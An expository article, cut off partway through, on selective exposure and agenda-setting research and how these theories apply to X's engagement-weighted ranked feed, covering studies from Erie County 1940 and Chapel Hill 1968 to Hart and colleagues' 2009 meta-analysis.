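# Selective Exposure and Agenda-Setting in Algorithmically Ranked Feeds

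## Ranked feeds, exposure and salience: the basic terms

Selective exposure and agenda-setting are theories about how people get political information and how it affects them. Selective exposure is the claim that people favour information that agrees with their existing views. Agenda-setting is the claim that when the news media emphasise an issue, the public comes to think it important. Researchers developed both theories for newspapers and broadcasting, where editors chose the content and audiences chose the outlet. On social media, much of that choosing now happens in a ranked feed, a personalised list of posts that a statistical model selects and orders.

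### One story in 1968 and in 2026

A newspaper reader in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in October 1968 might have seen a story about rising food prices. A wire-service reporter would have written it, and an editor at her paper would have picked it from the day's wire copy and put it on the front page under a wide headline, rather than on page fourteen. Every subscriber would have received that same front page, but the reader herself chose to subscribe to this paper instead of a rival, and to read the story about prices and skip the one beside it.

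Her granddaughter came across a similar story in 2026 on X, formerly Twitter. A reporter still wrote it and a newsroom still decided to publish it, but she did not follow the newsroom's account. X's software retrieved the post from all the public posts because it resembled things she had reacted to before. A model then estimated how likely she was to like it, reply to it or dismiss it. X's engineers had already set how much each reaction should count, and the resulting score put the post third on her screen, below a cousin's holiday pictures. She read the headline and typed a reply. No editor compared food prices with the day's other issues and decided that they deserved third place. A neighbour who opened the app at the same minute may not have been shown the story at all.

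The granddaughter's way of getting news is now the more common one. The Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and reported that social media and video networks had become the most widely used way of accessing news. According to DigiconAsia, 54% of respondents had got news there in the past week. These networks moved ahead because use of television and news organisations' own sites and apps fell by more than theirs did. In 2021, as Press Gazette noted, social and video networks stood at 56%, while the other two stood at 63% to 64%. The share of people who call these networks their main source of news did grow, from 22% to 30% in five years. All of these figures depend on what people recall, and the usage figures count someone who glimpsed one headline the same as someone who read for an hour.

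### From inventory to engagement

The path from a published story to a reader's reaction in a feed has four stages. The inventory is all the posts that the feed could show a user at a given moment. Ranking selects posts from the inventory and orders them. Exposure is what appeared on the user's screen. Engagement is the user's recorded reactions: clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the code X published in August 2026, describes how the system handles a single request. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts, keeps 50 after scoring, and delivers 35. The extra 15 replace any posts that a final check removes as spam or rule violations. A user who stops after ten posts has been exposed to ten. If she likes one of them, her engagement is that like plus the time she spent on the rest.

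Much confusion about feeds comes from measuring one stage and drawing conclusions about another. For example, a finding that conservatives mostly share conservative articles is about engagement. The same people may have scrolled past many liberal articles, or the feed may never have shown them any, and sharing records would look the same in both cases. *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) notes that studies built on follower networks and sharing records cover millions of people but contain little information about exposure. Software that records volunteers' screens does capture exposure, but its sample is self-selected and mostly leaves out phones.

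Such records are scarce. In a large experiment on X in 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues offered participants extra money to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they saw (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 599, or about one in eight, ran the extension at the end.

The stages also form a loop, since the model ranks tomorrow's posts partly by today's engagement. Di Marco and colleagues write that if engagement serves as the main stand-in for relevance, a post that attracts reactions may become more visible and so attract more of them.

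### Chronological and ranked feeds

Before platforms introduced ranking, users saw a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. A ranked feed adds posts from accounts the user does not follow and reorders posts, moving some up and others down and leaving many unseen. Gauthier and colleagues confirmed from their participants' screens that X's ranked feed both added and reordered posts in 2023.

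Adding posts from strangers and reordering posts act on different stages of a feed. In a chronological feed, the inventory consists of posts from the accounts a user follows, ordered by time. Once a platform adds posts from strangers, the inventory becomes, in principle, nearly everything public on the platform, and it has to be narrowed down. Reordering alone would keep the same inventory and change only which posts from it the user sees. When researchers move people from one kind of feed to the other, both changes happen at once, so they cannot tell from that comparison alone which one produced an effect.

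A chronological feed is a useful baseline, but it is not neutral. An account that posts forty times a day takes up forty places in it each day, while a careful columnist who posts once a week takes up one, which a user who logs in at the wrong hour will miss. Most people also don't use a chronological feed. The ranked feed is the default on X, and 76% of the participants in the 2023 experiment were already using it when they enrolled.

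### The scoring rule

To order posts by expected engagement, a platform needs to turn several possible reactions into one number. The usual rule is a weighted sum:

score = Σ wₖ × pₖ

Here pₖ is the model's estimate, based on past behaviour, of the probability that a given user will react to a given post in way k, for instance by liking it. People at the company choose wₖ, the weight attached to that reaction.

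An invented example shows how the choice of weights can change which post a user sees first. The model gives post A a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. Post B is more provocative, with a 0.04 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply. If both reactions have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.09, so A comes first. If the company weights replies at 10 and leaves likes at 1, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54, so B comes first. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases. With likes weighted at 1, B comes first whenever replies have a weight above 1.5.

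### What X predicts now

X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, so its feed is the one that outsiders can describe in most detail. In the description that accompanied its code in May 2026, X (2026) listed fifteen reactions that its model predicts for each post. Eleven of them count in a post's favour:

- liking, replying, reposting, quoting and sharing
- clicking on the post, opening the author's profile, expanding a photo and watching a video
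- lingering on the post
- following its author

The other four count against it: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. Nothing on the list measures the accuracy of a post, the importance of its subject or the user's agreement with it. A feed of this kind can favour one political side or one issue without any term for politics in the sum, because the model predicts more reactions to those posts.

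The system follows the stages set out above. One component collects recent posts from followed accounts. A second searches posts from all other accounts by representing the user's history and each post as a list of numbers, then retrieving the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. The model scores the remaining posts, and those with the highest scores go through. It scores each post independently of the other candidates, whereas an editor laying out a front page compares stories to decide which one goes at the top.

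The May description left out the weights. X added them in August 2026, along with its filters and more of the ranking code, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code predicts about sixty things and gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, the same ten-to-one ratio as in the invented example. With X's weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B scores 0.27. These scores are exactly half the earlier totals, and the order is the same because multiplying every weight by the same amount doesn't change the ranking.

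The weights for hostile reactions are much larger in size than these. A report has a weight of −234, 468 times the size of the weight for a like. But the weights multiply predictions about one viewer's reactions, not counts of other people's, so the claim that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports are rare, so the predicted chance of one is normally tiny and would barely affect the score if the weight were small. With a weight this large, even a small chance can change the ranking. If the model gave post B a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report from this user, B would lose 0.234 and end up at 0.036, well below A.

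X makes several adjustments after computing the sum. It multiplies the score of a post from an unfollowed account by 0.75, which would lower B's 0.27 to about 0.20. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts never keep less than 25%. This reduces the advantage that prolific accounts have in a chronological feed. A further step holds back posts that are too similar to others already chosen, so X does consider the feed as a whole, but for variety rather than importance.

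These numbers change over time. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives the weights from a release after 24 November 2026. The table compares them with the August values, which come from the blog post, except for the "not interested" value, which also comes from Mick.

| Predicted reaction | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply, when user and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
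| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The penalty for "not interested" grew in absolute terms, as Mick says, but the weight on likes grew faster, and only the ratios between weights affect the order. "Not interested" weighed as much as 86 likes in August and 79 in the later release. The weight on copying a link fell from the equivalent of 40 likes to 28.

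Both readings come from outsiders who went through the code with the help of AI, and they agree where they overlap. Nobody outside X can confirm that its servers run exactly the code it publishes. Mick found that the public code lacked the last switch for a new penalty on posts that fish for replies, and could only guess that the penalty was in force. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers objected that an earlier release, from January, was of little use for understanding how X works. The general form of the rule is better supported than any single weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explained that Twitter's first published formula, in 2023, was also a weighted sum of predicted reactions with a heavy penalty for negative ones. The company had already revised the weights by the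 time that article appeared, so a finding about "the algorithm" should specify the platform and date.

### Where the two theories apply

Selective exposure concerns how users' own choices shape what they are exposed to. A newspaper reader in 1968 chose by subscribing to a paper and by turning to one article rather than another. A user of a ranked feed chooses by following accounts, which changes her inventory, and by clicking on posts or scrolling past them, which is engagement that the model takes into account. Laboratory experiments generally find that people have a moderate preference for congenial information, meaning information that supports what they already believe.

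A user may see mostly congenial posts for reasons other than that preference. Her friends and colleagues may share her politics and post accordingly, so her surroundings supply mostly agreeable information. Researchers call this de facto selectivity. The ranking may also have narrowed what she sees, which is usually called a filter bubble. All three causes can affect the same person at once, and exposure data alone cannot separate them.

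Agenda-setting research studies the effects of exposure. Its central term is salience, which has two senses. An issue's salience in the media is how prominent the coverage makes it, through front-page placement, headline size or the number of stories. Its salience to a person is how important it seems to that person. An agenda is a list of issues in order of salience, and researchers measure the media agenda from coverage and the public agenda from surveys. Agenda-setting is the transfer of salience from the media agenda to the public agenda, which two researchers tested on undecided voters in Chapel Hill during the same 1968 campaign. They could measure the media agenda from a handful of newspapers, magazines and broadcasts that the whole town shared. In a ranked feed, an issue's prominence depends on how many posts about it reach a user's screen and how high they appear, so there may be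 as many media agendas as users.

The two theories also classify posts differently. For example, one post might blame the government for food prices while another defends its record on them. The two posts are opposites in terms of selective exposure, because a partisan will prefer one to the other, but equivalent in terms of agenda-setting, because both expose the reader to the issue of food prices. A feed could therefore show users only their own side of every argument and still leave them all thinking about the same issues.

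## Selective exposure: the preference for agreeable information

Researchers have changed their minds more than once about whether partisans prefer information that supports their side. Most accepted the preference in the 1950s, many had dismissed it by the 1970s, and in the mid-1980s the idea returned in a weaker, more conditional form. The confusion arose partly because researchers used the term "selective exposure" for several different things.

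### What counts as selective exposure

Selective exposure involves a choice, so researchers can detect it only when people could have had information from either side. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009), a review that pooled 91 studies, gives the example of Nixon supporters who paid less attention than other voters to news against Nixon. This may not be selective exposure, because the same people might pay less attention to news of every kind.

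Selective exposure is distinct from selective perception and selective retention, which describe what people do with information once they have it. Suppose a supporter of the government reads that food prices have risen. If she blames greedy shopkeepers because that suits her views, that is selective perception. If a month later she remembers only the paragraph about rising wages, that is selective retention. Both can happen to someone who reads equal amounts from each side.

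Some psychologists use "confirmation bias" as another name for selective exposure, but the term also covers habits of reasoning. For example, someone who wants to find out whether a stranger is an extravert might ask "Do you enjoy parties?" rather than "Do you enjoy spending time alone?" Hart and colleagues left studies of this habit out of their review because the stranger can answer no, so choosing a question that fits a guess is different from choosing information that supports it.

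De facto selectivity, in which a person's surroundings supply agreeable information, is the hardest phenomenon to distinguish from selective exposure because the person can end up reading the same things either way. Repetto (2023), in *Attitudes in a Polarized World*, discusses it together with selection that people initiate themselves, since both help keep polarized views in place.

Under this definition, a partisan who reads the other side's newspaper to rebut it is not engaging in selective exposure. Her motive is to defend her views, but she is choosing uncongenial information. Her choice is not evidence of an open mind either. In a 1969 experiment that Hart and colleagues describe, people chose more uncongenial information when it looked easy to refute. A researcher who only counted articles would have recorded them as willing to hear the other side.

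A villager whose only newspaper shares his politics has no rival paper to turn down, so his reading shows de facto selectivity but not whether he prefers agreeable news. If a rival paper began delivering to the village and he ignored it, that would be better evidence of a preference, though he might like the old paper for its football coverage. If he had moved to the village because he liked its politics, he would have been choosing his neighbours more than his news.

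### Erie County, 1940

The idea entered media research through a study of the 1940 presidential election between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, and published the results in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. According to Lowery and De Fleur's *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, interviewers called at every fourth house in May and used the answers to select about 3,000 people, from whom the researchers drew four matched groups of 600. They interviewed one group seven times between May and November. To check whether repeated interviewing was changing people's answers, they interviewed each of the other groups just once more during that period, and found little effect.

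About half of the voters had already made up their minds in May. The researchers could also predict many votes from how well off a person was, whether he was Protestant or Catholic, and whether he lived in the country or in town. Among the people for whom these facts most strongly predicted a Republican vote, 74% voted Republican, and among those for whom they most strongly predicted a Democratic vote, 83% voted Democratic.

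The campaign converted only about 8% of voters from one candidate to the other. For about another 14%, it seemed to turn a latent leaning into a decision, which the researchers called activation. Campaign material aroused these voters' interest, so they paid more attention to the campaign. They picked out material that fitted their existing leanings, and then decided to vote that way. The researchers wrote that voters selected "political material in accord with their own taste and bias", and thought this was true even of people who had not yet decided.

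The interviews recorded which speeches voters had heard and which articles they had read, which is better evidence of exposure than of preference. Most American newspapers backed the Republicans in 1940, and Roosevelt was a much better radio performer than his opponent. Republicans in Erie County favoured newspapers and Democrats favoured radio, as expected if each group sought out its own side. But a Republican who took a newspaper out of habit would also have read mostly Republican arguments. A prosperous Protestant farmer probably also had neighbours who voted as he did and passed on what they had read.

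### Festinger's mechanism

*The People's Choice* described a pattern without explaining why anyone should want agreeable information. The psychologist Leon Festinger supplied a reason in 1957 with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. A car purchase shows how the mechanism is supposed to work:

1. A buyer commits himself by choosing one car over another.
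2. Whatever he knows in favour of the rejected car, or against his own, now conflicts with what he has done.
3. The conflict is unpleasant, and it is worse if the decision was important.
4. He wants to reduce it. He could sell the car, but it is easier to collect more reasons for having bought it.
5. He therefore reads advertisements and reviews that praise his car and passes over those that praise the other one.

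The same steps would apply to a voter who has settled on a candidate. Before step 1, a person has no commitment to defend and so has little reason for a one-sided search.

Festinger predicted that the preference for supporting information would be strongest at moderate levels of dissonance. People with little or no dissonance have no motive to seek information on either side, while those with a moderate amount should look for support. If the dissonance becomes extreme, changing their minds may be the easiest way to reduce it, and they may start looking for information against their own position. This makes the theory hard to test. Unless experimenters measure dissonance separately, they can interpret a preference for opposing information either as a failure of the theory or as a sign of very strong dissonance.

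### Klapper's protective net

Joseph Klapper, a researcher at Columbia University, made selective exposure part of a general explanation for why the media rarely changed people's minds. Klapper (1957), in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication*, noted that reinforcement was about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, and nine times as common in a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York. He argued that media messages reach people only through other influences, which usually favour the views they already have. These influences included selective exposure, perception and retention, which he said formed "a kind of protective net" around each person.

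Other factors also help keep opinions from changing. People belong to groups that share their opinions, and they risk losing friends by changing sides. Group members whom others turn to for advice tend to be especially loyal to the group's standards. Commercial media need large audiences, so they avoid challenging widely accepted opinions.

Klapper thought the media could still change minds when these influences were absent or also favoured change. On a new issue, for instance, people have no settled opinion to protect and their friends have not yet taken sides. He also pointed out that unopposed propaganda is very effective, but can only exist where nearly everyone already accepts its message. The villager with one newspaper is in a similar position. His neighbours and his newspaper support the same opinions, so an observer could not easily tell which one maintains his.

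The conclusion became more widely known than its qualifications. Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes* recalled "reinforcement, not change!" as a slogan that turned up in countless student essays. The ten-to-one ratio is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Klapper equated reinforcement with "constancy of opinion". A voter who paid no attention to the campaign and voted as she had always intended would count as constant. Until the last days of the campaign, at least half of the people interviewed in Erie County had ignored the political material in any given medium. The ratio therefore shows that opinions were stable, but not that the media, or people's choices among them, kept opinions stable.

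### The objection from free choice

Jonathan Freedman and David Sears challenged this evidence in a 1965 review of 14 research reports. As Hart and colleagues summarise it, the review contrasted natural settings with the laboratory. In everyday life, audiences did lean towards agreeable content, but their surroundings also offered mostly agreeable content. In experiments, where people could choose freely from both sides, the results were as likely to contradict the preference as to confirm it. In *Selective Exposure to Information* (1967), Sears and Freedman asked directly whether people have any psychological tendency to prefer supportive information.

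The experiments conflicted. In a 1961 experiment, mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then chose between speeches on each side. They overwhelmingly chose the speech that agreed with them. But in several experiments that Sears ran in the mid-1960s, participants leaned towards the opposing side.

This left de facto selectivity as the simpler explanation of the field data, and interest in selective exposure faded. But Freedman and Sears had not shown that the preference was absent, since a modest preference that other motives could override would also produce mixed results. Someone may pick an opposing article because its arguments are new to her, or because she needs it for a task. In the mid-1980s, two reviewers working from about twice as many reports concluded that the preference does appear under some conditions, such as when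 people are strongly committed to a view.

### What 91 studies showed

Hart and colleagues tried to settle the matter by combining the results statistically. They collected studies up to February 2008, covering 300 separate groups of participants and just under 8,000 people in all. Most of the studies followed the same plan. A participant states an opinion, reports a habit such as smoking, or makes a decision, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The experimenter then offers a list of articles on the same subject, usually as titles or short summaries. Half support the participant's position and half contradict it, most often two of each. The experimenter records which ones the participant wants to read.

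Hart and colleagues converted every result to *d* so that they could compare studies that used different scales. *d* is the difference between the preference for congenial and uncongenial information, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. A *d* of zero means no preference, and a negative *d* means a preference for uncongenial information. The average was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39), and a second calculation that allowed for true differences between studies gave 0.38. By convention, this is a small to moderate effect.

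They also expressed the average as an odds ratio, using a standard conversion:

odds ratio = e^(1.81 × *d*) = e^(1.81 × 0.36) ≈ 1.92

If each participant had to choose between a congenial article and an uncongenial one, about 66 in 100 would choose the congenial one. Later writers often report this result as 1.92 congenial choices for each uncongenial one.

The ratio means something different if participants can accept or reject each article separately. Suppose they accept 60% of congenial articles, which is odds of 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.92 then implies odds of 0.78 for uncongenial articles, so participants accept about 44% of those, or one for every 1.4 congenial articles. Participants do not come close to excluding opposing views in either case.

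Effects also varied widely around the average. In one 1965 experiment, *d* was 3.32 among heavily committed smokers, while in another from the same year it was −1.50 for one group. For political issues the average was 0.46, which would mean about 70 congenial choices in 100 if people had to choose between congenial and uncongenial information.

### Defence and accuracy

Hart and colleagues attributed the differences to two motives. Defence motivation is the wish to protect one's existing views, as in Festinger's theory. Accuracy motivation is the wish to get things right. They expected people to prefer congenial information more strongly when motivated by defence, and to favour the most useful information, whichever side it came from, when motivated by accuracy.

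The table gives some of their averages for *d*. The figures for commitment come only from studies that compared different levels of it.

| Circumstance | *d* when high | *d* when low |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the issue and lasting values | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Commitment to the view | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Confidence in the view | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Quality of the congenial information | 0.41 | 0.00 |

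Most of these differences fit the idea that people choose agreeable information to defend their views. People were more selective about issues such as abortion, which touch their values, than about a hiring decision invented for the experiment. They were less selective when they felt sure of their view, presumably because an opposing article is less threatening to someone who thinks they can answer it. The figures for closed-mindedness are less certain than the others because they are based on six groups at each level.

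More surprisingly, the preference for congenial articles was strong when the opposing articles came from experts and disappeared when they came from novices. People seem to avoid opposing arguments only when the arguments are good, whereas someone who wanted the truth should be keen to read an expert who disagrees with her.

Usefulness had the largest effect. When the congenial information was more useful for what participants had to do next, *d* was 0.54. When the uncongenial information was more useful, the preference reversed and *d* was −0.39, or about two uncongenial choices for each congenial one, though this result rests on only 11 of the 300 groups. In a 1964 experiment, people who expected to take part in a debate chose more articles from the other side, since they would have to answer its arguments, while those who expected to write an essay supporting their view chose more articles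 from their own side. Freedman and Sears had already suspected that usefulness might guide people's choices more than agreement does.

Some findings were unexpected. Participants who had just faced opposing arguments were no more selective than those who had received no arguments, although dissonance theory suggests that they should be. People were also no more selective about decisions they could no longer reverse, and by one of the two methods of calculation they were less selective. Together, the circumstances that Hart and colleagues linked to defence and accuracy explained only about a fifth of the variation between groups.

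### Doubts about the average

An average of published studies will be too high if researchers publish the studies that find an effect and withhold those that don't. Hart and colleagues checked for this by plotting each result against its sample size. If small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, the plot would have shown a gap, but it did not. Results averaged 0.35 in journals, 0.28 in unpublished papers and 1.00 in dissertations, which is not the pattern to expect if journals had favoured large effects. Hart and colleagues suggested that the long controversy had made editors willing to print negative findings.

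This is reassuring but not conclusive. Judging a plot by eye is a rough test, particularly when the studies differ as much as these do. Only 15 of the 300 groups came from dissertations and unpublished papers. Hart and colleagues also had to drop seven articles that did not report enough statistics, and authors may be less likely to report full statistics when they find no effect.

Another problem is that nearly every item on the list participants chose from took a side on the same issue. They could not pick the football results, and usually could not pick a neutral article. The experiments therefore measure which side people prefer when they read about an issue, not how often they would choose to read about it. Someone who never looks at political news at home might still show a clear preference in the laboratory. Cable and web audiences, whom researchers studied later, can choose something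 other than politics.

The length of the list may also matter. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, describe an experiment by Fischer and colleagues in which people preferred congenial information when they had ten items to choose from. With only one item on each side, they leaned towards the uncongenial one, perhaps because such a limited choice made them want to appear self-critical. A list of four titles also bears little resemblance to a newsstand, let alone a feed, and later experimenters added cues such as rank and like counts.

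Most of the participants were students in North America or Germany, and half of the groups date from 1981 or earlier. Newer studies offer more realistic choices. In *Attitudes or Emotions as News Compasses?*, Spreen and Jost (2026) report an online experiment in Germany in June 2025 in which they showed 1,002 people news about migration that was supportive, balanced or opposing. They wanted to compare the influence of people's attitudes with that of their emotions at the time, which a design based only on agreement would miss.

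### Seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement

People may prefer agreeable information because they are drawn to agreement, because they want to avoid disagreement, or both. The standard experiment cannot separate these motives when choosing one article means giving up another.

Outside the laboratory, seeking agreeable information and avoiding disagreeable information can have very different results. Suppose a reader sees four articles a week that she agrees with and four that she disagrees with. If she finds a new source and adds four more agreeable articles, the disagreeable share of her reading falls from half to a third. It also falls to a third if she instead drops two of the disagreeable articles. A study that reported only shares would not distinguish between these changes, although she still reads all four disagreeable articles in the first case and only two in the second.

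Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, set out to measure the two tendencies separately. He recruited readers of two partisan American news sites, the left-wing AlterNet and the right-wing WorldNetDaily, in February and March 2005, and 727 completed the study. Each chose the issue that interested them most from gay marriage, social security reform and civil liberties. The software then showed the headline, source and a two-line excerpt for five current news items on that issue, and participants ticked as many as they wanted to read. They next rated how much support for their own opinion they expected in each item and, separately, how much support for opposing opinions. A news story can contain plenty of both, so an item could score high on both scales. Finally, participants had 15 minutes to read, while the software timed how long each story stayed open.

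Expected agreement clearly affected what people chose. Each extra point on the agreement scale, which ran from 2 to 10, raised the odds of ticking a story by about 28%. Each extra point of expected disagreement lowered the odds by about 6%, though this result was only marginally significant. People seemed to want support for their views much more than to avoid challenges to them.

Once they had opened a story, the aversion disappeared. They spent about 9% longer reading for each one-point increase in disagreement, compared with 2% for each one-point increase in agreement. Garrett did not take this as proof of open-mindedness. People may read opposing arguments slowly because they are looking for flaws in them, which would be selective perception of the stories that remained after selective exposure.

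The participants were unusual in a way that helps his argument. About three-fifths called themselves strong partisans, roughly three times the national proportion, and all of them already used a partisan site. If even these people made little effort to avoid the other side, ordinary readers probably make less. The order of the questions is a more serious weakness, because participants rated the stories after ticking them, and some may have decided that a story agreed with them because they had just chosen it.

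Garrett's result also depends on stories that mix the two sides. He expected that people forced to choose between an outlet that almost always supported their views and one that almost always challenged them would pick the supportive one. He also warned that a news service could guess its users' politics and leave out opposing views. The users' weak aversion to disagreement would then offer little protection, because they would no longer decide what to leave out.

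### Before and after a decision

Chaxel and colleagues returned to Festinger's claim that people become selective once they have something to defend. In their first experiment, participants considered whether to buy a digital camera and whether to stay at a resort hotel. They moved a slider to show which way they were leaning, and could then look up real user reviews before deciding. The researchers used a slider because asking for a "preliminary decision", as others had done, might itself make people feel committed.

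In this and two further experiments, participants showed no preference for reviews that supported their leaning. Many said they aimed for a balance of positive and negative information. In the third experiment, participants could also search after making their choice, and they then showed the usual preference for supportive information.

This fits Festinger's mechanism better than it fits the claim in *The People's Choice* that undecided voters already seek out their own side. But other experimenters have found a preference for agreeable information before the final decision, usually after asking participants to name a provisional favourite. Buying a camera is also a poor model for voting, because party loyalty can date from childhood and a committed partisan may reach every new issue with her choice already made.

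Although the participants searched in a balanced way, they interpreted the reviews as more favourable to their preferred option than the content warranted, both before and after choosing.

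## Agenda-setting: how news coverage shapes what the public thinks important

By the 1960s, Klapper and others had persuaded most researchers that the news media seldom changed which side a voter took. But coverage that left a voter's views on crime and the Vietnam War unchanged might still influence which of the two she thought about when she voted.

### The two agendas

McCombs, in *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, describes the media agenda as a pattern of coverage over a period such as a week, a month or a year, in which a few issues are covered heavily, others lightly, and many hardly at all. The term is neutral and does not imply that anyone planned the ranking, which results from countless daily decisions by journalists and their supervisors.

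Pollsters usually measure the public agenda by asking a version of Gallup's question, "What is the most important problem facing this country today?" They then rank issues by the share of people who name each one. Someone who answers "crime" hasn't ranked the other issues, so the resulting agenda describes the population but not any individual in it.

Agenda-setting is the claim that news coverage changes which issues the public thinks important. A match at one moment between the issues the news covers most and those the public ranks highest is only a first step towards proving this, because it does not show that the public's ranking changed or that coverage caused the change.

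The idea of agenda-setting predates the term. In *Public Opinion* (1922), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that most public affairs lie beyond people's direct experience, so people respond instead to "the pictures in our heads", which come largely from the news. He compared the press to a searchlight that moves restlessly from one episode to the next. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote, in the line that later writers quote most, that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Cohen was writing about foreign policy, which most readers know only through the news.

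### Persuasion, framing, priming and agenda-building

Suppose newspapers put food prices on their front pages every day for two weeks. If more readers then name food prices as one of the country's main problems, that is agenda-setting. Persuasion is a change in opinion, such as a reader coming to support price controls. Framing occurs if the articles blame price increases on greedy supermarkets and readers start to think about greed instead of bad harvests. Priming changes the standards people use to judge politicians, as when readers begin to rate the president mainly on prices. Agenda-building puts an issue on the media agenda. For example, an opposition party might have drawn coverage to food prices by holding a press conference outside a supermarket every morning.

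These effects can overlap, and researchers disagree about how to distinguish them. Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007), in *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, separate them by what happens in memory. Agenda-setting and priming depend on accessibility, because coverage makes an issue easier to recall. Framing depends on applicability. For example, a report that connects taxes with unemployment might lead its audience to judge tax policy by its effect on jobs. Scheufele and Tewksbury suggest that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, while framing probably requires people to pay attention.

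Accessibility alone cannot explain agenda-setting, however, because people can easily recall things they consider unimportant, such as an advertising jingle. Weaver (2007), in *Thoughts on Agenda Setting, Framing, and Priming*, points out that an issue's salience to a person can mean either how important it seems or how readily it comes to mind, and that the two are correlated but not identical. Gallup asks about importance, but a respondent who answers in two seconds on the telephone may be reporting whatever came to mind first.

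### Chapel Hill, 1968

The first empirical test of agenda-setting took place in Chapel Hill during the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts. Between 18 September and 6 October, they interviewed 100 people who had not definitely decided how to vote, since campaign news seemed most likely to affect them. They asked, "What are you most concerned about these days?" and then which two or three main things the government should do something about, regardless of what politicians were saying.

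A trial that spring had shown that nearly all the political news reaching the town came from nine sources: two Durham newspapers, two Raleigh newspapers, the *New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. McCombs and Shaw collected the campaign coverage from these sources from 12 September to 6 October, sorted it by subject, and classed each item as major or minor by length and position. A television story was major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was one of the first three in the broadcast. A newspaper story was major if it led the front page, or if it ran under a three-column headline and dealt substantially with politics.

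The correlation between how much major coverage each main campaign issue received and how many voters named it was .967, where 1 would be a perfect match. For minor coverage, the correlation was .979.

The match covers only a limited part of the news. Almost half of the major items were about the contest itself, such as campaign events and analysis of who could win. The five main issues together made up 22% of major items: foreign policy had 10%, law and order 6%, and fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights about 2% each.

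For major items, the correlation between an outlet's coverage and voters' priorities ranged from .96 for the *New York Times* and .94 for the *Durham Morning Herald* to .63 for CBS and .30 for both *Time* and *Newsweek*. McCombs and Shaw concluded that voters shared the media's composite picture of what mattered. That picture existed because most of the sources broadly agreed, partly because many of them relied on the same wire services. Some later writers forecast that agenda-setting would weaken once audiences scattered among more outlets.

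### All the news, or only one side's?

The pooled result could hide much selectivity. If Humphrey's supporters followed only news about Humphrey, and Wallace's only news about Wallace, their combined answers might still resemble the total coverage. McCombs and Shaw called this possibility selective perception, but they described selective reading and viewing, which is closer to selective exposure.

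The candidates' different campaigns made it possible to check whether voters attended only to their own candidate. Foreign policy made up 64% of the issue coverage that concerned Humphrey and his running mate, and law and order made up 23%. For Wallace and his running mate, the figures were 26% and 52%. If voters had attended only to their own candidate, the two camps should have had noticeably different priorities.

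Forty-five of the 100 voters leaned towards one of the three candidates. McCombs and Shaw compared the priorities of each candidate's supporters with the issues in all of an outlet's news, and then with the issues in that outlet's news about the supporters' own party. They did this for four outlets, and separately for major and minor items, which made 24 comparisons. Voters' priorities matched all the news better in 18 of them and own-party news better in five, with one tie. Among Wallace supporters, for instance, the correlation with major items in the *New York Times* was .89 for all news and .25 for news about Wallace's party. Among Nixon supporters, by contrast, the correlation with the *Durham Morning Herald* was .59 for all news and .88 for Republican news.

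Eighteen out of 24 is less decisive than it sounds. The 45 people were split into three groups averaging 15 each, and the 24 comparisons are not independent tests because each group appears in eight of them. "All news" also includes own-party news, so even a voter who read only about Nixon would match the total to some extent.

The own-party measure also has a statistical disadvantage. The nine sources carried only 28 major items in total that linked Wallace's ticket to one of the five issues, so any single outlet can have carried only a few. An issue ranking based on so few stories is largely due to chance and will correlate poorly with almost anything. Several of the own-party correlations for Wallace supporters are zero or negative, as expected from a very noisy measure.

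McCombs and Shaw also interviewed uncommitted voters, who were the least likely to be selective. In the experiments that Hart and colleagues pooled, people with little commitment to a view showed only a slight preference for information that supported it. McCombs and Shaw's result is reasonable evidence that undecided voters in 1968 took in news about all the candidates, but it shows little about partisans.

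### How much can five issues show?

A correlation of .967 would be overwhelming evidence if it covered 500 issues. With five, a close match is much easier to get by accident. The standard rank correlation compares each issue's place on the two lists:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here d is the difference between an issue's two ranks and n is the number of issues. With five issues, the formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/20.

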